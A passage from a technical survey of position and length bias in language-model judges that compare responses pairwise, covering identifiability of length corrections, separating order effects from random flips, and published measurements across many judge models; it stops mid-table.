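Both methods give each judge a single position term. If a judge favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others, and these preferences nearly cancel, that term would be close to zero and the model would treat most of the judge's contradictions as noise. Cai and colleagues simulated position effects that varied at random from pair to pair. At the largest variation they tried, the Kendall correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 for human votes alone. So the ranking can remain accurate even if κ poorly describes the position effect on any one pair.

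The statistical model also counts a fixed verdict as noise if the scores don't capture it. One call in each order isn't enough to distinguish such a verdict from a random flip.

### Why the same method fails for length

The *BayesJudge* paper models position only. It suggests that a length term could work in the same way, but leaves the test to future work. The proposed term needs a quantity whose sign flips when the responses swap places. The length of the first response minus the length of the second does flip, but a preference for longer responses doesn't, because it favours the longer response in both orders. The term would therefore describe a judge that prefers the longer response in one order and the shorter one in the other.

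In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that the problem is more general. Suppose every response has its own quality score and one fixed length. Pick any number δ, add δ times its length to each response's quality, and subtract δ from the length coefficient. The log-odds become:

[θ(a) + δx(a)] − [θ(b) + δx(b)] + (c − δ)[x(a) − x(b)] + κ

The terms in δ cancel, leaving the original equation, so the predictions are the same as before for every pair, in both orders and for any number of repeats. Verdicts alone can identify only κ and each response's *apparent quality*, θ + cx, up to a shared constant. For 30 responses, the model has 32 unknowns, and the verdicts can determine only 30 combinations of them. They cannot determine the harmless constant that can be added to every score, or the split between quality and length bias.

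Here are three invented responses with apparent qualities of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.0, and three explanations of them. Length is in hundreds of words.

| Response | Length | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 0.6 | Quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C | 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Best response | | C | B | A |

All three explanations give C log-odds of 1.0 against A. Under the first, C leads by 1.0 on quality. Under the second, it trails by 0.2 on quality and gains 1.2 from being 200 words longer. Under the third, it trails by 1.0 on quality and gains 2.0 from length. If κ is 0.4, all three predict that the judge picks C 80% of the time when C comes first and 65% when it comes second. The evaluator can recover κ from those two percentages, since half the difference between their log-odds is 0.4, but can't tell which response is best.

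The proof requires each item to have one fixed length. When the items are chatbots, answer length varies from question to question, so a fit can compare each chatbot's long answers with its short ones. But this comparison requires assuming that the long answers are no better, which is a new version of the same problem.

### Where the published estimates come from

Evaluators who fit this model do get a value for c, because fitting programs usually include a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before any data arrive. A common prior treats quality scores and c as normally distributed around zero. Among all the explanations that fit equally well, it selects the one with the smallest scores and coefficient overall. Xu and colleagues show that, once the data have settled the apparent qualities φ, the estimate is:

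c = λN Cov(φ, x) / [λN Var(x) + 1/τ²]

N is the number of responses, λ is the strength of the prior on quality and τ is the spread of the prior on c. Apart from some shrinkage, the estimate of c is the slope of a line fitted to apparent quality against length. The prior therefore treats any tendency for longer responses to look better as bias. With the settings that Xu and colleagues used (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the three-response example gives c = 1.0/2.1 = 0.48 and ranks B first. That ranking comes from the assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

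Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from four judges. For each set, they fixed c at several values, refitted everything else and measured how well the model fit the data. The fit was the same at every value, to four decimal places. Even the largest sets, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, provided no information about c. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the experiment mainly confirms that more data will not help. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object to people reporting debiased scores as if the data had determined them.

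### When the usual assumption helps

The correction works if quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they are unrelated by design. Each set had 30 answers, each a short overview of the Moon made from six statements that could be true or false. An answer's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. In about half of the answers, they followed every statement with an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no facts. The task was to find the five answers with no false statements, and recall is the share of those five that a method found.

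In this experiment, x records whether an answer has the extra clauses, not its word count. This matters because GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every test pair with equal content but marked down obvious filler. The table shows eight of the fifteen judges.

| Judge | Sets | c | κ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
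| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap judges, although only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had enough sets for a significant result. Seven stronger judges already found all five answers, so their recall could not improve. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B could barely tell true statements from false ones, which no correction could fix. Strong judges still had position bias. With a κ of 1.36, Claude-Opus-4.8 would pick the first slot on about 80% of evenly matched pairs.

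The joint model was no more accurate than a much simpler method, in which Xu and colleagues estimated apparent quality without a length term and then subtracted the part predicted by a linear function of x. Mean recall for the five biased judges was 0.85 with both methods. A majority vote over the two orders gave 0.61, the same as no correction, because swapping the order does not correct for elaboration. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, including the length term lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

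When better responses tend to be longer, correcting for length also removes real differences in quality. In simulations, the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. This threshold was higher when the bias was strong or the set of responses was large. It depends too much on the setting to serve as a rule, and an evaluator who knew the correlation would already know a good deal about quality.

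Correcting for word count lowered recall on two real datasets. On machine-written news summaries with human scores, recall of the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each question, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 itself favours detail, so the Nectar ranking may share the bias that the correction is meant to remove.

The paper reports a benefit outside its own benchmark on LLMBar, where some of the worse answers are deliberately attractive. On one such subset, a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement hardly changed (94% to 93%). But for this test Xu and colleagues fitted the correction to human labels, so its success does not show that the usual assumption would have worked without those labels.

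### Two ways to supply the missing information

One remedy is to test the length correction against reliable verdicts on a small number of pairs. The evaluator fits the model with and without the length term and keeps the term only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 60 sets of responses, drawing 100 random samples of trusted labels for each. With ten or more labels, the method never applied a harmful correction, though with only 60 independent sets, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 6%. With 40 labels, it accepted helpful corrections only 59% of the time, and recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if it had always corrected. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on one set, but an evaluator can reuse the decision on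 whether to correct for similar sets.

This remedy assumes that the trusted labels do not share the bias, but there is a real risk that they do if they come from another language model. Reusing the decision also assumes that quality and length are related in the same way in later sets. The labels only help to choose between two fits, and the value of c still comes from the prior.

The other remedy is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The short and long versions share one quality score, so when the judge compares them, θ cancels:

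log-odds(long over short) = c[x(long) − x(short)] ± κ

In the three-response example, the evaluator could write a 300-word version of A that adds no information and have the judge compare it with the original in both orders. The sign of κ depends on which version comes first, so averaging the log-odds over both orders leaves only the length term. This comparison would separate the three explanations, because with position removed, the judge would pick the longer version 50% of the time if c is 0, 77% if c is 0.6 and 88% if c is 1.

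The researchers tried this with four judges, using answers in a plain and an elaborated version. They measured the evidence about c in nats, where one nat means that one value of c makes the data 2.7 times as probable as another. The evidence rose from 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content to 172.7 nats with forty. When they analysed the same verdicts with a separate quality score for every version, the evidence was zero. In the paired analysis, a weak prior on quality still moved the estimate of c by 0.09 on average from its value without a prior, and a strong one moved it by 0.66.

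The paired design assumes that lengthening a response leaves its quality unchanged. This holds by definition in the Moon benchmark, where quality is a count of true and false statements. In ordinary writing, an added explanation may make an answer clearer, and a cut may remove something the reader needed. The design also assumes that the judge reacts to lengthened copies as it does to responses that were long from the start. GPT-4o-mini gives reason to doubt this, because it reacts in opposite ways to elaboration and filler, which would give values of c with opposite signs.

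## What a contradictory pair of verdicts means

When a judge picks the first slot in both orders, position may have decided both verdicts. The judge may instead have a stable preference for one response that a random flip reversed in one order. Or the two responses may be so close in quality that almost anything could change the verdict.

The four methods assume different mixes of these causes. Discarding the pair makes sense if position decided the verdicts, and averaging the verdicts makes sense if the two responses are close in quality. Wei and colleagues explain contradictions by a bias towards one slot plus random flips that are equally likely on every pair. The joint model also includes a constant bias towards one slot, but it assumes that verdicts are most random when the responses are close in quality.

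When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a judge contradicts itself only if its verdicts vary by chance or are affected by the order of the responses. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, order must be the cause, though a very slight position bias is then enough. We need data to show how much of the disagreement comes from order and how much from chance, and whether either is concentrated on close pairs.

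### Separating order from chance

An evaluator can separate order from chance by running the judge several times in each order. For one pair, let p1 be the probability that the judge picks c when c comes first, and p2 the probability that it picks c when c comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p1(1 − p1) in one order and 2p2(1 − p2) in the other. The average is the disagreement within orders:

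W = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

Now take one run from each order. They disagree if exactly one of them picks c, which gives the disagreement between orders:

B = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

B is the probability of contradictory verdicts, and W is the repeat disagreement d averaged over the two orders. Subtracting one from the other leaves a square:

B − W = p1² + p2² − 2p1p2 = (p1 − p2)²

If order makes no difference, p1 equals p2 and the judge disagrees with itself as often within an order as between orders. If instead p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.4, the between-order rate B is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 and the within-order rate W is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. The excess is 0.25, which is the square of the difference between p1 and p2. This judge contradicts itself between orders 58% of the time on this pair, and chance accounts for 33 of those 58 percentage points.

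Because the excess is a square, opposite preferences don't cancel. If a second pair has p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.9, PB over the two pairs is zero, but the average excess is still 0.25. In general, the average excess equals PB² plus the variance of p1 − p2 across pairs, so a large excess with a PB near zero means that order affects the verdicts in opposite directions on different pairs.

The test needs at least two runs in each order, which means at least four calls per pair. The estimate for a single pair can be negative by chance, so it is only useful as an average over many pairs. The runs must also be independent. If the service returns a stored answer when it receives the same prompt, W comes out too low and the excess too high. If the judge can declare a tie, the excess becomes half the sum of three squared differences, one each for c, r and a tie.

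The excess measures how much order changes the verdicts, not how strongly the judge favours a slot. When two responses are exactly tied, a judge with no randomness that favours a slot only slightly has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which gives the largest possible excess.

Sometimes an evaluator can detect an order effect without repeating anything. W can never exceed one half, so a judge that contradicts itself on more than half of all pairs must be responding to order. *Who Judges Matters* applies this limit to four families of open models. Gemma 2 contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, so order accounts for at least 28.8 percentage points of its rate. Yi 1.5 did so on 53.4%, which puts the minimum at 3.4 points. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) stayed under the limit, so their rates alone could be explained by either order or random flipping.

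### The test on real judges

Zarei and colleagues collected the data that the test needs, but used them to check how stable their results were. They ran the same prompts three times on 50 of their articles, with the summaries before the article and no tie option. The first two columns of figures are their percentages, and the last is calculated by subtraction.

| Judge | Within orders (W) | Between orders (B), range over three runs | Excess due to order |
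|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 45.3–46.7 | 43.7–45.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8 | 42.3–46.3 | 29.5–33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1 | 31.0–32.7 | 26.9–28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9 | 20.7–26.0 | 5.8–11.1 |

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's contradictions come from order, while more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's come from chance. GPT-OSS-120b's PB in this layout was only −1 percentage point, so the contradictions that chance doesn't explain must come almost entirely from opposite leanings on different pairs. The two judges with the most random variation, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5-mini, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-OSS-120b samples its words at random during that phase, and GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting.

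*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model called JEV to repeat seven political science studies. JEV named the same winner on 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, so W was 1.4%. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Subtracting W leaves about 7 percentage points attributable to order in each. In the first study, JEV leaned towards the second statement by an average of 3.6 points, but in the other its average lean was only 0.3 points. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have found a position bias only in the first study, even though order changed about as many verdicts in both.

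Equal disagreement in the two orders doesn't rule out position bias. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had two judges compare two Gemini models' answers to 80 questions, ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5's runs disagreed 2.9% of the time in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreed 6.2% and 7.6% of the time, and the same model won overall in every run. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for these two judges. But a judge with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1 would disagree with itself 18% of the time in both orders, even though order strongly affects its verdicts. The stable overall winner is also weak evidence, because one of the Gemini models was clearly stronger. Ayyagari acknowledges that this gap could hide a position effect on closer pairs.

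### Shi and colleagues' three measures

The largest study of the question is older. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. They used three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the judge receives the same prompt repeatedly.
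- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, which is coverage when ties are impossible.
- *Preference fairness* runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to +1, for one that always picks the second.

The formula for preference fairness multiplies the number of contradictions favouring each slot by that slot's share of all contradictions, subtracts one product from the other and rescales the result. It is simpler than it looks. If F is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot twice and S the share on which it picks the second slot twice, the formula gives

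S × S/(S + F) − F × F/(S + F) = S − F

which is PB with the sign reversed. Opposite leanings therefore cancel in preference fairness just as they do in PB.

Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and the best had more than 0.95. Shi and colleagues conclude that position bias is not random variation. High stability alone doesn't establish this, because even a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75. They ran each prompt three times, so with two options, the most common verdict always gets at least two of the three runs.

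Their figures still allow a rough version of the test. With three runs and two options, W = 2 × (1 − repetition stability). The table shows the results for six judges on MT-Bench, where ties were not allowed.

| Judge | Repetition stability | Implied W, % | Contradictory pairs, % | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0 | 24 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6 | 18 | +0.02 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 8 | 18 | +0.01 |
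| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 | 8 | 30 | +0.06 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 22 | 43 | +0.18 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20 | 24 | −0.04 |

For five of the six, contradictions clearly exceed what chance would produce, so the conclusion holds. GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet look almost perfectly fair, but order still accounts for 10 to 12 points of their contradictions. The exception is o1-mini, an early reasoning model, whose repetition stability passes as high even though chance explains nearly all of its contradictions. (The repeats covered only 96 of the 2,400 pairs, at a temperature of 1, so differences of a few points mean little.)

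The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's preference fairness was +0.01 on MT-Bench and +0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4's was +0.02 and −0.13. Prompt length had very little effect.

### Random flips are not spread evenly

Wei and colleagues' correction assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, but Yagubyan's 50 runs per question suggest that the rate varies. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their question. If that rate applied to every question, all 50 runs would agree on fewer than one question in a thousand, yet for each judge they agreed on at least 8 of the 29. The median question had a rate of only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of very unstable questions raised the average. The mean rate was 23.6% on the less stable half of the questions, where repeating the judgement helps slowly. Over all questions,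 a majority vote of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time, but on the unstable half even 50 runs were not enough to reach that level.

Because Yagubyan shuffled the order, about half of all pairs of runs had opposite orders. The disagreement among shuffled runs is therefore the average of W and B, or W + ½(p1 − p2)², which includes half of the order effect. An evaluator who shuffles the order and records it with each verdict can separate W from B without extra runs.

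Ayyagari's main experiment has no such mixture, because it kept the order of the answers fixed. Four judges at temperature zero compared the answers of ten models with those of a reference model, ten times each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user questions, two runs disagreed 4.9% of the time. If every comparison had the same flip rate q, that figure would imply a q of 2.5%, but the rest of the pattern calculated from this q is badly wrong.

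| Ten runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Predicted by a uniform flip rate | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which any run differed | 23% | 12.5% |
| Disagreement between runs on those comparisons | 22% | 39.6% |
| Share of those comparisons with a single dissenting run | 89% | 26% |

On seven comparisons in eight, the judge gave the same verdict in every run. On the rest, the splits were spread fairly evenly between nine to one and five to five. The average flip rate is about 3.5%, between the 2.5% that the repaired formula gives and the 4.9% that Wei and colleagues' published procedure would use.

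Ayyagari treats the unstable comparisons as ones between responses of similar quality. This is plausible, but neither study measured the difference in quality independently of the judge. An ambiguous question could also lead a judge to give inconsistent verdicts on two responses of quite different quality.

### Why verdicts vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero a model always chooses the word with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same verdict. But in Ayyagari's experiment, the rate at which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark), even though both models ran on the same cloud platform. Yagubyan found that 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict at temperature zero.

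*LLM-42* (2026), a paper on the software that runs language models, traces the variation to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the chip arranges its additions differently depending on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

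The user sees results vary because the request is processed in a different batch on each run. Rounding alone would not cause this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can give identical results every time for a given batch.

These differences are tiny, and they change the chosen word only when the top two scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. A judge that answers in one word should therefore flip only when its scores for the two verdicts are almost equal. A judge that explains itself first has more opportunities to flip, because one different word early on can change everything after it. If this account is right, flips at temperature zero should be concentrated in a minority of pairs, as they were in Ayyagari's data, though Ayyagari did not isolate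 the cause.

Chance may also push verdicts more in one direction than the other. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, give an example from a different setting, where "noise" means typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, and "bias" means social stereotyping. They took 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina, and asked four judges whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither. After they added errors to the text, verdicts changed from "neither" to a named person up to 120 times as often as the reverse.

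The study doesn't test whether random flips can be mistaken for position bias, but it gives reason to doubt the flip model's assumption that right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to flip. Comparing W and B doesn't require that assumption. If right and wrong verdicts flip at different rates, W and B remain equal as long as each rate is the same in both orders.

### Order effects on close pairs

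Order effects are also more common on close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* measured closeness independently, using teachers' rankings of school texts. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs that the teachers placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest ones. Of its contradictory pairs of verdicts, 97% favoured the first slot, whereas random flips on near ties would have split about evenly between the two slots. On a set of student essays, 97% favoured the second slot. GPT-5.4-mini therefore had a strong, systematic position bias, which decided verdicts mostly on pairs that were close in quality.

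Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rises with the gap in quality, but part of that result follows from how they measured the gap. They used the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, calculated from the judge's own verdicts with each contradiction counted as half a win. This gap can't exceed half the position consistency, so a judge that often contradicts itself will always appear to be comparing close pairs. The teachers' rankings don't have this problem.

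Zarei and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Their four judges gave contradictory verdicts on 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. But the summaries in contradictory pairs were barely more alike than those in other pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their average similarity was 0.876, compared with 0.868 for pairs with agreeing verdicts. For sentence structure, the figures were 0.375 and 0.371.

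The two results are compatible because similar texts and texts of similar quality are different things. Two summaries can select different facts and be equally good, or differ by one wrong number and be far apart in quality. Zarei and colleagues also matched all the summaries for length, and each pair described the same article, so similarity varied little. They suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose without a clear difference in quality. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, since they had no measure of quality.

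### Letting the judge answer "equal"

Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the prompt, and total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. The option should help if judges fall back on position because they have to choose. The study counted two kinds of disagreement: picking the same slot twice, and answering "equal" in only one order. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot twice on 12.8% of pairs, down from 27.1% without the option, but it answered "equal" in only one order on another 26.4%. Stable ties were rare. With the summaries first, it answered "equal" in both orders on only 5% of pairs.

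Offering "equal" as an answer also changed the verdicts of judges that almost never chose it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on one of 1,200 pairs, yet its contradictions rose from 53% to 70%. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini answered "equal" 0.5% of the time, and its share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 37% to 60%. GPT-4o-mini repeats its own verdicts about 98% of the time, so chance can't explain a change of that size; the wording of the prompt affected which slot it favoured.

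The option worked better when combined with a step that Zarei and colleagues call reflection. The judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compares the summaries on each criterion with both analyses in view. The combination reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either change. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, total disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%.

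Much of this improvement came from judges answering "equal", which they did in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini did choose a winner in both orders, it still contradicted itself 42% to 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, the figure was 7% to 21%. The median remaining disagreement was 43% on informativeness but 4% on fluency, where judges usually called the summaries equal. So the remaining contradictions were mainly in comparisons where the summaries covered different facts and the judge had to weigh one set against the other. Without human ratings, the experiment can't show whether any of these changes made the verdicts more accurate.

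### Why findings about current judges differ

Some studies from 2026 find almost no position bias in leading models, while others find that the order of the responses changes at least a quarter of their verdicts. Much of this conflict arises because the studies measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the share of verdicts for one slot is from one half. This distance is 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. When every verdict names a winner, it is half the size of PB, so a lean toward the first slot on some pairs cancels a lean toward the second on others.

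The measure used by Feng and colleagues combines position bias with chance. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. In Ayyagari's experiment, it disagreed with itself about 5% of the time with the order fixed, so chance could explain most of the changes on easy pairs. Random flipping would have to be much more common on hard pairs to explain the 25%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never varied in Ayyagari's experiment, so its overwhelming preference for the second slot in *BayesJudge* is very unlikely to be chance.

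The table compares results by model, task and closeness, and by whether the judge could declare a tie.

| Judge | Pairs | Ties allowed | Verdict changed after swap, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts, furthest apart | No | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts, closest | No | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers from six unequal models | Yes | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six answers from one model | Yes | 25 |
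| GPT-5-mini | Matched summaries, article first | No | 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | Matched summaries, article first | Yes | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | Matched summaries, article last | No | 49 |

For the same model, the rate of contradictory verdicts varies by a factor of three or more with how close the two responses are, and by a factor of nearly two with the layout of the prompt. The choice of model matters too, but models can only be compared fairly on the same pairs. For example, GPT-6 Astra's rate of under 2% in the large test of averaging came from benchmarks with labelled answers.

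A tie option makes contradiction rates harder to compare, because a change from "equal" to a winner then counts as a contradiction. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses that contained advertising, with ties allowed. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the responses were swapped, and the lowest rate for any judge was 24.4%. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5's verdicts agreed after a swap on 54% to 88% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro's on 54% to 79%, depending on the experiment and on what the prompt asked about the answers. As the paper notes, 50% is not the chance level for a judge that can declare a tie. A judge that chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie would agree with itself a third of the time, and one that almost always declared a tie would rarely contradict itself.

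The evidence therefore doesn't support a single explanation of contradictory verdicts. Order explains nearly all of them for judges that reliably give the same verdict on a repeated prompt, but chance explains half or more for some reasoning models. Contradictions are more likely when the two responses are close in quality. The position a judge favours can change with the task, the layout and the wording, so using one position term per judge is safe only within a fixed setup.

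### The experiment that would settle it

The remaining dispute is whether contradictory pairs contain usable evidence of quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on *JudgeBench*. They matched the correct answer on 60% to 69% of pairs with agreeing verdicts, but on only 47% to 51% of contradictory pairs. The lower range is weak evidence that contradictory pairs are uninformative, because the design would produce a similar result anyway. A judge that contradicts itself is right in exactly one of the two orders, so if the correct answers are divided evenly between the slots, the result will be near 50% regardless of the judge's ability.

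A better experiment would use pairs whose closeness is known from human ratings, such as the school texts, and run several current judges at least five times in each order, without a tie option. Five runs per order on 1,000 pairs would take 10,000 calls per judge. The evaluator would use one run from each order to find the contradictory pairs, then check whether the judge's leaning in the other eight runs matched the human preference. If it matched only half the time, discarding these pairs would lose nothing. If it matched clearly more often, averaging over repeated runs would be better. Vardasbi and colleagues found that their adaptive method, which makes extra calls on contradictory pairs, made judges more accurate. This suggests that the leaning would match more than half the time, but a judge that never varies between runs would show no leaning on these pairs.

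The same runs would test the two statistical models. If Wei and colleagues are right, W should be the same for close and distant pairs, and a judge should favour the same slot in both. If the joint model is right, W should fall as the gap in quality grows, while the difference in log-odds between the two orders should stay constant. Each study so far has only part of the data needed. Zarei and colleagues repeated both orders but had no measure of quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* had teachers' rankings but only one verdict in each order.

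## Whether length bias can be told apart from quality

More runs could settle the dispute over contradictory verdicts, but not the one over length. A longer summary may include a fact that a shorter one leaves out, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. A judge that rewards length tends to pick the same response in both orders, and so does a judge that recognises the better response. As the section on statistical models showed, verdicts alone can't separate length bias from quality. The evaluator also needs information from another source, such as human raters or responses edited to change their length but not their content.

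### Measuring length bias against human raters

Wei and colleagues use human raters. They split the pairs into a group where the raters preferred the longer response and a group where they preferred the shorter one (pairs of equal length go into the second group). Length bias is the difference in strict accuracy:

LB = P(cc when c is longer) − P(cc when c is shorter)

A judge that always agrees with the raters has an LB of 0. A judge that always picks the longer response is right on every pair in one group and wrong on every pair in the other, so its LB is 1. Mistakes unrelated to length lower both accuracies equally and cancel in the difference.

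Wei and colleagues call this a relative length bias because human raters also tend to favour longer responses. They argue that a judge standing in for people should share that tendency, so its preference for length counts as bias only where it exceeds the human one.

All 54 of their judges had a positive LB, and the table shows seven of them. Its last two columns are reconstructed from the published figures and the share of pairs in which raters preferred the longer response (57.5% for summaries and 55.5% for conversations). These values are approximate because the published LB includes a correction for flips.

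| Judge | Strict accuracy | LB | Strict accuracy, longer preferred | Strict accuracy, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Liusie prompt, summaries | 0.632 | 0.084 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, Rafailov prompt, summaries | 0.667 | 0.197 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Zheng prompt, summaries | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, Xu prompt, conversations | 0.610 | 0.029 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
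| GPT-4o, Zeng prompt, conversations | 0.580 | 0.402 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Zeng prompt, conversations | 0.536 | 0.531 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng prompt, conversations | 0.423 | 0.581 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

These judges differ mostly on the pairs where the raters preferred the shorter response. GPT-4o's LB of 0.029 is about one standard error above zero, so GPT-4o may have no length bias relative to the raters.

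LB was generally larger for conversations than for summaries, averaging 0.34 and 0.18 respectively among the judges with published figures. GPT-4o with the Guo prompt was an exception, with an LB of 0.135 on conversations and 0.193 on summaries. Telling the judge to ignore length didn't remove the bias. The Wang prompt does this explicitly, but GPT-4o with that prompt still had an LB of 0.137 on summaries, in the middle of the range for that model.

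Unlike position bias, length bias had no negative correlation with accuracy. Wei and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has taught commercial models to favour length too strongly. The mix of pairs gives a simpler reason for the missing correlation. Since people preferred the longer response slightly more often than not, a judge that leans towards length gains at least as many correct verdicts as it loses. A rule that always picked the longer response would have a strict accuracy of 0.575 on the summaries and 0.555 on the conversations, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than that with every prompt. (Strict accuracy is generous to such a rule, which never contradicts itself.)

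*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows that the mix of test pairs can hide much of a judge's bias. It applies the same kind of measure to judges of answers about images, testing for length bias and *informativeness bias*, a preference for the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original pairs. The more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of those pairs, and when the researchers removed pairs until that share reached 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

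### Does strict accuracy keep position out?

Position bias could change the result if LB were measured in only one order, so Wei and colleagues use both. They prefer strict accuracy to averaged accuracy because averaged accuracy gives credit for contradictory verdicts, which they attribute to position. They reason that position bias can't produce a cc outcome and so shouldn't affect strict accuracy.

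But position bias can prevent a cc outcome. Suppose position decides some pairs, and on the rest the judge is right 90% of the time when c is longer and 60% when c is shorter. Strict accuracy in each group is the share of pairs that position doesn't decide, multiplied by 0.90 or 0.60. The table compares two such judges. For the first, position decides 20% of pairs in both groups. For the second, it decides 10% of the longer-preferred group and 40% of the shorter-preferred group.

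| | Position decides 20% and 20% | Position decides 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
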